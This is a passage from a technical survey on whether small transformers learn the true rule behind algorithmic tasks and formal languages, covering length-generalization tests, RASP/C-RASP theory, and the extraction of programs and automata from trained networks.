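A single-stage model attends to the correct next number and several larger ones, and the feed-forward layers apparently select among them. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention. On lists eight times as long, 8.7 did, compared with 3.1 in the first attention layer of two-stage models.

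In two-stage models, each attention layer's role depends partly on the gap between the current number and the next one. Without the second layer, most of these models still chose the next number correctly when it was 1 higher, but they could no longer sort whole lists. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each layer to attend to a wrong number. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output could change the answer when the correct gap was small, but had almost no effect at a gap of 20. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the answer at larger gaps.

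At medium gaps, the first layer also seems to set an upper limit on the numbers the second layer attends to. When the researchers made the first layer attend to a particular number x, the second layer usually attended to numbers between the current number and x. This did not hold when x was very close to the current number, so the upper limit cannot explain success on the most crowded lists, where the first layer's handling of small gaps probably matters more.

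Single-stage models fail in fewer settings than the two-layer experiments suggest. In one experiment where each layer had two attention heads, every model was single-stage, yet all of them generalized to longer lists. Models with one layer also generalized if that layer had two heads. The problem seems to come from making a single head handle every gap, rather than from a lack of depth.

### Initialization as a cause

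Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the algorithm by changing the size of the initial weights. They trained 100 models in each condition on lists of 16 numbers from a vocabulary of 128:

| Initial scale, first layer | Initial scale, second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients, so it probably develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second has little left to learn. Task difficulty also matters. Nearly all models trained with a vocabulary of 64 were single-stage, while most trained with 512 were two-stage. Widening the internal vectors made single-stage models more common.

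This experiment used a fixed data order, so it does not show whether a different order could also change the algorithm. In the bracket networks of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, initial weights and data order had about equally large effects on unfamiliar strings. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that the combination can matter more than either factor. They trained 278 transformers on questions about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new kind of question. The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy afterwards on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park paired the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of others, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights or data order would do in a new pairing.

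Averages over a few runs can hide such splits. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The chance of landing in the high cluster rose gradually with model size, but a single run at each size could make the improvement look sudden.

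### When the simpler solution generalizes better

Networks that used only the layer they needed did not generalize better at sorting than networks that used both, but they did at finding the smallest number in a list. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture on this second task, with 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096 and repeats allowed. Again, some models needed the second attention layer and others did not. The single-stage models did better on longer lists.

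The two types had different weaknesses. Two-stage models struggled when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage models were worse with repeated numbers. Repeats are difficult because their attention adds up. If the minimum has attention score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score a₂, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

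Longer lists have many more numbers close to the minimum. The average gap between the smallest number and the next is about 240 in a list of 16 and about 16 in a list of 256. Longer lists therefore expose the weakness of the two-stage models on this task, whereas in sorting they expose the weakness of the single-stage models.

A formal measure of simplicity is also not enough to show whether a model learned the rule. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort ten numbers. Late in training, the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges, and the local learning coefficient fell, which indicates a simpler solution. The loss on ordinary lists also fell, but the loss on lists with closer numbers did not. Training on lists with smaller gaps produced a different arrangement, in which one head copied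 numbers and the other counteracted it.

### Short inputs in place of long ones

A shuffled list of 16 consecutive numbers reveals the weakness of a single-stage sorter more directly than a list of 200, because it changes only the gaps between numbers. The longer list also changes how many numbers there are, so a failure could come from either change. But a model that sorts the short list might still fail on longer ones, because its attention could become too diffuse over hundreds of numbers.

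Short inputs can also reveal failures. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one unusually large gap and found that every model, including the two-stage ones, failed abruptly once the gap was large enough. Models trained on longer lists failed at smaller gaps because large gaps were rare in their training data. Testing on longer random lists would miss this problem, since large gaps are even rarer in them.

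A similar test for the permutation task could use 100 swaps in a row. Every swap is an odd permutation, so this sequence contains 100 odd permutations, while a random sequence of the same length contains about 50. A model that finds parity by counting odd permutations would have to handle a count that almost certainly never occurred in training. An associative model would only have to combine pairs of permutations, as on any other sequence.

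## What passing or failing a length or depth test shows

A test result is evidence about the rule only if networks that have learned the rule and networks that have not would tend to score differently. If R stands for "the network has learned the generating rule", Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | pass) / P(not R | pass) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(pass | R) / P(pass | not R)].

The last factor measures how much a pass changes the odds. A network that looks only three places to the right for a carry gets about 98% of random fifty-digit sums right, so it is as sure to pass a test with a 90% threshold as a network that can carry over any distance. The factor is then about 1, and the pass hardly changes the odds. A failure can be just as uninformative, because networks with learned position vectors tend to fail beyond their training lengths whichever rule they have learned.

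### Failing with much of the rule in place

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to untrained vectors for the new positions, not to the size of the position numbers. Beyond the training range, accuracy with learned vectors is near chance. Accuracy drops less sharply with fixed sine and cosine waves, which have a value at every position. Earlier researchers restored length generalization by drawing position numbers at random from a larger range during training. This helped only partly for parity, because longer strings also contain numbers of ones that did not occur in training.

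A tester can isolate the effect of length by adding symbols that the network does not need. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) does this by placing extra symbols in front of the part of the input that contains the answer. Networks that found the answer by its content stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 symbols, 53 times the original length. Networks that found it by its position barely generalized, although the task was not obviously harder. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes. It fits one attention head to attend to the previous symbol, applies the same head to longer inputs, and measures how often the previous symbol still gets the most attention. The paper proves that if it always does, length generalization is exact.

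Attention can also become too diffuse. Suppose the right symbol has an attention score that is higher by Δ than the scores of its n − 1 competitors, which are all equal. Its share of the attention is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

With Δ = 5, the share is 83% among 32 symbols, 37% among 256 and 3.5% among 4,096. The network still ranks the right symbol first, but the other symbols increasingly determine the average. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the share shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the scores stay within fixed bounds. One remedy that *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reviews is to multiply the scores by log n. This turns e^Δ into n^Δ, which grows faster than the number of other symbols if Δ is greater than 1.

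The extreme remedy is to give all the attention to the symbol with the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows that this removes the thinning completely but cannot correct errors in the scores. With this change, one set of trained weights was still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The change is therefore useful for diagnosis, because if a failing network recovers, its scores already ranked the right symbol highest. Friedman and colleagues made the same change with one-hot attention, which slightly improved accuracy on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

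Small errors also add up over a long input. Liang and colleagues found that their looped networks did not reliably repair a damaged state, so an early mistake affected later steps. Strict scoring makes the decline in accuracy look steeper. Altabaa and colleagues count a string of n bracket pairs as correct only if the network predicts the exact set of legal symbols at all 2n + 1 positions. Suppose a network is right at 99.9% of positions, with independent errors. It gets 94% of strings right at n = 32 and 60% at n = 256, so it passes a 90% threshold at the first size and fails at the second, although its error rate per position is the same.

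Sometimes a model fails a length or depth test because of the form its answer must take. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, reason before answering, it solved most of their tasks up to size 128, but not brackets or binary addition. For 128 bracket pairs, it had to write 257 lists of legal symbols, and a single wrong list made the whole answer wrong. The researchers think this format probably explains the failures on brackets. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of the responses, depending on how the numbers were laid out, ran out of space and were counted as errors. Excluding these responses would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes, but would not have changed the final grade.

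### Passing without the rule

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested the same addition networks on long sums of random numbers and on long sums with a carry through every place. They marked digits of equal place value with the same letter, so that 54 + 37 became `a5b4+a3b7`. With these labels, networks that wrote the answer in the normal order could add longer random numbers than those in training, but they did not generalize to longer carry sums at all. Networks that wrote the last digit first passed both tests, and most runs solved the 50-digit carry sums perfectly once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. Both groups would have passed a test on random sums alone. When the researchers made long carries common in the training data, the networks that used the normal order generalized to longer carry sums too.

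The most recent symbol can also reveal the answer, because in some automata it often determines the state. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains networks to predict an automaton's state after every symbol, on strings of up to 50 symbols, and tests them on strings of up to 500. A network that had to answer at the symbol's own position could read the symbol directly, so the researchers put a separator after each symbol and ask for the state only at the separator. The network then has to get information from other positions.

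Training many networks and selecting one that succeeds is another way to pass. Altabaa and colleagues train 27 configurations with five random seeds each and count a task as passed if any of the 135 networks succeeds. If each network had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or about 74%. The successful network has to pass at every tested length, so the result shows that training can produce such a network, but not that it usually does. Selecting a network by its test results also makes the test strings part of the search, so a fair check of that network needs new strings.

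### The RASP conjecture

Researchers want to predict which tasks a transformer should generalize on. RASP, a programming language from 2021, describes computations as steps that a transformer can carry out. A program can transform each position separately, or select earlier positions and combine their values as attention does. It cannot use loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues' restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers and almost no arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it cannot, for example, compute the middle of the input.

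Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can represent the rule for all lengths.
2. The rule has a simple program in RASP-L.
3. The training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails elsewhere.

The evidence came from seven tasks. Networks generalized to longer sequences on the four that have short programs, which were counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Counting networks trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols were nearly perfect up to 150. Networks did not generalize on addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols, for which the researchers could find no short program. The third condition also mattered, since counting networks trained on sequences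 of a single length did not generalize.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a simple model of why this happens, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data. In the bracket experiments of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, both Equal-Count and Nested fit the training data, and Equal-Count has the shorter program because it is one part of the Nested rule. The model would predict Equal-Count every time, but most two-layer networks leaned toward Nested, so program length alone does not determine which of two competing rules a network learns. This result does not contradict the conjecture itself, which makes no prediction here because the data violated its third condition.

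### C-RASP and an idealized learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task lies outside it. C-RASP has one. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a count or a true-or-false value at every position. A program can count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". An extended version can also refer to nearby positions or to whether a position is, say, even.

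*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues, gives a seven-line program for Dyck-1. The right-hand column shows its values on `())(`:

| Line | What it computes at each position | Values on `())(` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening brackets so far | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | Closing brackets so far | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | Violation: line 1 is less than line 2 | no, no, yes, no |
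| 4 | Violations so far | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | Line 4 is zero | yes, yes, no, no |
| 6 | Lines 1 and 2 are equal | no, yes, no, yes |
| 7 | Lines 5 and 6 are both true | no, yes, no, no |

The last value of line 7 is the verdict, so the program rejects the string. Lines 1, 2 and 6 alone make up Equal-Count, which would accept it.

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs when the rule has a C-RASP program, but the proof does not cover ordinary training. For each n, the learner starts with the transformers that can read up to n symbols. It keeps those that match the rule on every string of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for position-based attention to distant symbols.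 For any rule with a C-RASP program, there is a length N₀ such that every transformer picked for a larger n is right on all strings of up to n symbols.

The proof relies on the complexity staying bounded, which leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once n/2 exceeds all of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

This learner avoids the problem that Li and colleagues built into their training data because it sees every short string, and `)(` alone rules out Equal-Count. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit and the lowest complexity, neither of which ordinary training guarantees, and it gives no value for N₀. The guarantee of failure is weaker. The learner may still generalize from n/2 to n on a rule that the idealized transformers cannot express, and the proof shows only that it fails for some larger gap between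 training and test lengths.

The theory correctly predicted whether real networks would generalize on each of 17 regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata can recognize. The researchers trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. The researchers chose each network's settings by its performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results show what networks can achieve with favourable settings.

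### How long a conclusive test would have to be

A tester may find that a network and the rule agree on every string up to some length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows when, for C-RASP programs, this implies that they agree on all strings. Any two programs that define different languages have a shortest string on which they disagree. Let f(c) be the length of the longest of these shortest strings over all pairs of programs of size at most c. This maximum exists because there are only finitely many programs of size at most c. Two such programs that agree on all strings up to length f(c) therefore agree on all strings.

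The main theorem is that no algorithm can compute f(c), or any upper bound on it, for every c. This is true even for programs of depth two, which count the positions where a condition on other counts holds. Therefore, f grows faster than any computable function.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether an equation such as x² + y² = z³ has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. For example, they encode 2 × 3 = 6 as `xx` followed by three copies of `zzyZZY`, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's. C-RASP can check by counting that the blocks have equal sizes. If f were computable, a computer could try all strings up to the right length, find out whether this program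 differs from one that rejects everything, and so decide whether the equation has a solution.

The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers whose precision inside attention grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision is fixed everywhere, a bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the network, and in the worst case strings of that length are necessary. For example, a small one-layer network can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 20, distinguishing it from a network that rejects everything takes a string of at least 1,048,576 symbols.

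These are worst cases over all rules of a given size, and specific rules are often much easier to tell apart. The string `)(` separates Equal-Count from Nested. Dyck-1 and its version limited to depth 4 first disagree at ten symbols, on `((((()))))`. For a depth limit of D, the shortest string that separates the two has 2(D + 1) symbols. Since a program can write D in binary, the length needed grows exponentially with the number of digits in D, even for this simple family. Yang and colleagues suggest that their bounds are one reason real networks fail to generalize perfectly. Untrained positions and thinning attention seem to be more immediate explanations for failures at a few hundred symbols on simple languages.

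### Seven theories and the same networks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares C-RASP with six other theories on the same tasks. Altabaa and colleagues trained each network on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings. They counted a task as solved if one network had at least 90% accuracy at every input size, after adjusting for guessing on tasks with a single answer.

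| Theory | Main assumption | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head looks at a single position | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with gates that compare a sum with a threshold | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Information moves between positions only by counting | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Positions exchange limited messages but compute without limit | 8 of 16 |
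| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later symbols | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Rules that depend on every bit are hard to learn | 5 of 6 |

C-RASP was the most accurate of the theories that cover all 16 tasks. It predicted 13 outcomes correctly, only three more than a theory that always predicted failure would have, because 10 of the 16 outcomes were failures. One of C-RASP's correct predictions also depends on the success of a single network. If that network had failed and every other outcome had stayed the same, C-RASP would have scored 12 and the theory that always predicted failure would have scored 11.

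That network learned Dyck-1 with no depth limit. It was trained from one of five seeds in one of the 27 configurations, a medium-sized model with a start symbol and no positional encoding. The result is impressive because the network generalized to strings that were both longer and deeper. Random bracket strings get deeper as they get longer, with an average maximum depth of about 9 for 32 pairs and about 27 for 256.

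With a depth limit of 4, the results were almost the reverse. Networks trained on strings of a given size solved both Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size up to 256, but no network trained on sizes up to 32 solved either language at 256. C-RASP has programs for both languages, so these are two of its three wrong predictions. One possible reason is that counting by attention yields the depth divided by the position. A depth of zero is then zero at every length, but a depth of 4 appears as 4 divided by the position, which shrinks as the position increases.

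In a separate experiment on parity, the networks did not fit their training data, so a length test would have been uninformative. They trained on 65,536 eight-bit examples. Only 256 such strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times, but training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Unlike the networks of Liu and colleagues, these received only one label per string. C-RASP cannot express parity, so it correctly predicts the failure, but Altabaa and colleagues point out that this is the wrong explanation for networks that cannot fit even 256 strings.

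Results on binary addition are also hard to interpret. The networks learned addition only for small inputs. At larger sizes, accuracy varied widely between seeds and improved with more data, which suggests that the networks were hard to train. The digits weren't labeled with their place value, so a failure on longer numbers could come from finding the wrong digits as easily as from losing a carry.

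The third miss leads to the main objection to C-RASP. The task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol after it. In `bacbda`, the last symbol is `a`, which also appears in second position, so the answer is `c`. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot express this task, but 5 of the 27 configurations learned it and extended it to size 256. Real attention can search for a matching symbol, while C-RASP gives equal weight to every position it counts. For a related family of lookup tasks with a parameter m, Altabaa and colleagues also prove that a C-RASP program must have size at least proportional to 2^m/m, whereas a single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional to m.

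Altabaa and colleagues also object that current theories do not account for how positional encodings affect learning. Sine and cosine encodings worked for looking up a numbered position, relative encodings worked for the `bacbda` task, and only using no encoding worked for unlimited Dyck-1. A researcher who tried only one of these options would have reached a different conclusion about at least two of the tasks.

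### A test for one language

Suppose a network is trained to predict the legal next symbols in Dyck-2 strings up to 40 symbols long and 4 levels deep. This prediction format already excludes some competing rules. After `()`, for example, a rule that checks only totals would allow another closing bracket, but the training labels mark it as illegal. Altabaa and colleagues chose the format partly because it is hard to design incorrect strings that rule out every shortcut.

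Several other rules still fit all the training data. The network might handle nesting only up to depth 4. It might find an open bracket only if it is at most 39 symbols back, the greatest distance possible in training. It might also work only at positions 1 to 40. A fourth candidate, which uses only the last nine symbols, fits most of the data. Four prefixes can tell these rules apart. The legal closing bracket is `)` in each case, and a "pair" is `[]`:

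| Test | Prefix | Symbols | Depth | Distance back to the open bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | `[][[(` and ten pairs | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| Depth | `[[[[(` and ten pairs | 25 | 5 | 21 |
| Position | thirty pairs and `(` | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance | `(` and thirty pairs | 61 | 1 | 61 |

Each rule produces a different pattern of results:

| Rule | Baseline | Depth | Position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
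| Stack of any size | right | right | right | right |
| Stack limited to depth 4 | right | unreliable | right | right |
| At most 39 symbols back | right | right | right | unreliable |
| Positions 1 to 40 only | right | right | unreliable | unreliable |
| Last nine symbols | unreliable | unreliable | right | unreliable |

The baseline and depth prefixes differ only in their second symbol, and neither is longer than the training strings. If a network passes on the baseline prefix but fails on the depth prefix, length cannot be the reason. The position and distance prefixes contain the same symbols in a different order and end at the same depth. So if a network fails only on the distance prefix, the cause is not untrained positions or unfamiliar totals.

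Each test needs many versions that vary the types of bracket in the pairs. Every prefix should also appear with round and square brackets exchanged, and the network should get credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so that a constant answer scores zero. Two more checks separate causes that the table does not distinguish. Numbering the baseline's symbols from 37 to 61 instead of 1 to 25 changes their positions without adding any symbols. Repeating the distance test with one-hot attention shows whether the network had given the correct bracket the highest attention score but spread too much attention over other symbols.

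A network that passes all four tests might still fail at a greater depth. To find out, the tester can add opening brackets one at a time, which, with ten pairs at the end, reaches a depth of 20 within 40 symbols. Recording the depth at which each network begins to fail is more informative than a single pass mark. The tester should do this for every seed, after using other strings to choose the network's settings, and report how many networks match each row of the table.

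## Recovering programs and automata from models that pass and models that fail

Passing all of these tests does not show how a network computes its answers, but a program or automaton extracted from the network could. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to extract programs from small GPT-2-style transformers trained on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They call the method decompilation, after the recovery of source code from compiled software. They expected it to work only on networks that generalize to longer inputs.

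### From weights to a program

The method first rewrites the network as a program with the same outputs in D-RASP, a version of RASP with ordinary softmax attention. The program starts from two variables, the symbol and the position number at each place in the input. One operation scores pairs of positions, a second averages a variable using those scores, a third transforms each position separately, and a fourth turns a variable into scores for the output symbols.

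Inside the network, symbol and position are hard to tell apart because the first layer receives their sum. Let t_i and p_i stand for the symbol and position at place i, and let E and P be the matrices that turn them into vectors. The attention score between places i and j is then

(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ M (E t_j + P p_j),

where M combines the query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of symbol or position with symbol or position. The symbol–symbol term contains the table EᵀME, which has a row and a column for every symbol in the alphabet. A reader can look up in it how strongly one symbol attends to another. The same expansion works layer by layer.

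Layer normalization is an obstacle because it divides each vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the separate contributions can no longer simply be added. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a trained constant. The rewriting is exact only if this change does not alter the network's behaviour.

The resulting program is usually far too long to read. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network yields a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network yields one of 16,201,616. The second step therefore removes everything that has no causal effect. Each connection gets a trainable gate that, when closed, replaces whatever the connection carries with a constant. Training keeps the outputs close to those of the original network and penalizes open gates. Both networks had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and their programs shrank to equivalent three-line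 versions that compute each symbol's share of the string and choose the largest.

In the third step, the method tries to replace learned tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "same symbol", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the scoring operations, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the per-position functions. The researchers interpreted the rest by looking at the numbers and sample inputs and outputs.

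Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. The two match on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues then choose the shortest program that passes.

The program for copying a list without repeated symbols has two attention steps. The first records, at each position, the symbol that came before it. The second finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the current symbol and copies the symbol at that position. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, for example, after writing 23 the program finds the position preceded by 23 and writes the 6 that is there. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

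### Which networks yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that every position vector was trained. For each task they kept the network that generalized best and counted it as generalizing if it scored at least 90% on lengths 101 to 150.

| Tasks | Generalized | Of these, gave a program | Did not generalize | Of these, gave a program |
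|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The paper's detailed results match these totals, but the six networks that failed did so in different ways. The networks for binary addition and one of the languages had not learned their tasks even at the training lengths, where they scored 50% and 68.1%. The parity network scored 93.9% at those lengths. Only the other three fitted the training lengths almost perfectly and then failed on longer inputs, as a network with a shortcut would. One of these three scored 88.3% on the longer inputs, just below the 90% mark.

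Some of the successes were also easy, because three of the nine programs for formal languages use no attention. In the language of strings containing only 1s, another 1 and the end marker are always legal, so the program always gives the same output. The other two programs only look up which symbols may follow the current symbol, which is the full rule for those languages.

The program for strings with an even number of a's is harder to judge. It finds the position of the start symbol and passes that position and the current one to a learned function whose output alternates. The researchers found no simple replacement for this function. It might compute the difference between the positions or have memorized "odd" or "even" for every position number. Because of the random shifts, training covered all the position numbers in the test, so a function that had only memorized them could still pass.

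Generalization and decompilation are also less closely linked when several networks learn the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled into a program, but the two groups were not identical. On a task with three interleaved majority questions, two networks gave a program although none generalized. On reverse copying, nine gave a program and eight generalized. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalized but only seven gave a program.

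The two thresholds could account for some of these cases. Suppose a network is right on all inputs up to length 100 and on 75% of longer ones, so it counts as failing to generalize. If all lengths up to 150 are equally common, a program for the correct rule would still match the network on about 92% of inputs and pass, even though it reproduces none of the errors that made the network fail.

### Four lines for brackets of depth four

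The shortest bracket program comes from a one-layer network trained on one type of bracket with a maximum depth of four. Its four lines do the following:

1. Average all symbols so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of start symbols, opening brackets and closing brackets.
2. Turn these three shares into a score for each possible next symbol.
3. Pass the scores to the output unchanged.
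4. Mark every symbol with a positive score as legal.

The second line contains the rule. Let o and c be the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, and s the number of start symbols, which is always 1. Huang and colleagues looked at the line's outputs on sample inputs and found that it allows

- an opening bracket if o − c < 4s,
- a closing bracket if o > c,
- the end of the string if o = c.

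The network has only the shares, but dividing all three counts by the same number does not change these comparisons. The start symbol's share serves as a unit of measurement because, as the string grows, it shrinks exactly as fast as the share that one open bracket contributes.

| String so far | Share of opening minus closing brackets | Four times the start symbol's share | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|
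| (empty) | 0 | 4 | `(`, end |
| `(` | 1/2 | 4/2 | `(`, `)` |
| `((((` | 4/5 | 4/5 | `)` |
| `(((()` | 3/6 | 4/6 | `(`, `)` |
| `(((())))` | 0 | 4/9 | `(`, end |

With one type of bracket, the depth determines which symbols are legal, so the three comparisons make up the whole generating rule for any string that has been valid so far. A counter with two thresholds is therefore not a shortcut for this language. The same program would fail with two types of bracket, because it ignores the order of the open brackets.

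The program does not cover strings that are already invalid. After `)(` the totals are equal, so it would allow the string to end, as Equal-Count would. This does no harm if the user also checks each symbol as it comes, because the first `)` fails that check.

The second line is also still part of the neural network, and the comparisons are the researchers' description of it. An exact comparison works at any length, but the network has to distinguish depth 3 from depth 4 by a difference of one start-symbol share, which shrinks from 1/21 after 20 symbols to 1/151 after 150. Accuracy was 100% up to length 100 and 98.3% for lengths 101 to 150.

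The networks of Altabaa and colleagues failed on brackets of the same maximum depth. On their longest test strings, the difference between depths 3 and 4 is only 1/513, so the network of Huang and colleagues might well fail at that length too.

Theoretical results on bounded brackets also seem to conflict. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* shows that C-RASP can express these languages. But *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that one logic used to describe transformers can define nesting of depth one but not depth two. That logic can refer to earlier symbols but cannot count them, and the four-line program relies on counting.

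Yang and colleagues prove that a restricted two-layer part of C-RASP cannot recognize bounded brackets either. The four-line program uses only one round of counting, but its task is easier. It predicts the next symbol of a valid string, which requires only the current totals. A recognizer must also detect earlier mistakes, which the final totals do not show.

At other depths the programs were more complicated. The depth-2 network gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights in the average. The depth-12 program had 14 lines and two per-position functions, one of which corrected mistakes made by the other. The depth-3 network yielded no program, although it scored 100% at every length.

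### What a failed extraction shows

Brackets of depth two, four and twelve have a rule that can be extracted, so brackets of depth three probably do too. Extraction failed on the depth-3 network at the normalization step, because replacing the division with a constant changed the network's behaviour too much. It failed for the same reason on the other four languages where a network generalized but yielded no program.

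A network can use that division to compute the right answer, as in Yao and colleagues' construction, where layer normalization removes the effect of position from the measure of depth. A network that worked this way would follow the rule, but the method would remove the normalization step before it could describe it. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* also suggests that normalization matters, because in its experiments on bounded brackets, arrangements that included normalization after a layer's computation led to better length generalization.

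One of the five languages, {0,1,2}\*02\*, may be a different case. A string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so a network must remember that symbol through any number of 2s, which C-RASP programs cannot do. The network still scored 100% up to length 150, but the failed extraction may be a better guide to what it learned. If the three symbols are equally common, the last twelve symbols are all 2s only about once in 530,000 cases, so a network that used only those twelve would almost never make a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design a hard test for this language.

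The method may also favour networks that generalize. A program has to match the network up to length 150, so if the network breaks down after length 50, the program must reproduce its wrong answers too. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor on longer inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six passed the normalization step, while the other three still matched on almost no inputs. So some failing networks behave fairly simply at the training lengths. A program for that behaviour would not explain the failures, because normalization starts to matter again at longer lengths.

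The choice of language is another source of bias, because D-RASP is closely related to C-RASP, the language researchers use to predict generalization. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs without position information define the same functions as C-RASP, if the programs round their numbers and use a restricted set of weights. A solution that is simple in another notation may have no short program in D-RASP. For instance, Nanda and colleagues described their modular addition network by a sum of five cosines, but D-RASP's library of simple operations contains no cosines.

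Huang and colleagues expect networks that fail on longer inputs to have no short program, so they treat a failed decompilation as a finding about the network. But a shortcut can have a shorter program than the rule. Equal-Count needs fewer lines of C-RASP than Nested, and Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a three-step shortcut that predicted most of their network's failures. The bracket networks of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues would be a good test. Many of them follow Equal-Count consistently, so a method that can extract shortcuts should produce a short program for those networks.

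### Asking a network for its automaton

An older approach recovers an automaton by asking questions about strings. It relies on a theorem, summarized in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), that two prefixes lead to the same state if adding the same ending to both always gives the same verdict. In parity, 0 and 11 lead to the same state, while 0 and 1 do not.

The L\* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, uses this idea. It asks for the verdict on particular strings, and it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. For parity it could proceed as follows:

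1. The empty string and 0 are even, but 1 is odd, so there are at least two states.
2. The string 10 is odd and 11 is even, so neither requires a third state.
3. The algorithm proposes an automaton with two states. If it is wrong, the answer includes a string that shows the error, and the algorithm adds states until the proposal fits.

Running a trained network on a string shows whether it accepts that string, but nobody can check a proposed automaton against the network on every possible string. *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) therefore adapts an approximate check from earlier work on recurrent networks. The check divides the network's internal vectors into regions, treats the regions as the states of a second automaton, and looks for strings on which the two automata disagree. The search stops after 30 seconds.

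They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 random strings of 32 symbols, with the correct state as the target after each symbol. There were nine languages and three runs for each. The extraction returned exactly the right automaton in 24 of the 27 runs and ran out of time in the other three, two on brackets of depth two and one on parity. Adriaensen and Maene then measured how well each network agreed with its automaton on random strings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

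| Language | Length 10 | Length about 100 | Length about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of ones only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strings of even length | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| Strings with a length divisible by three | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
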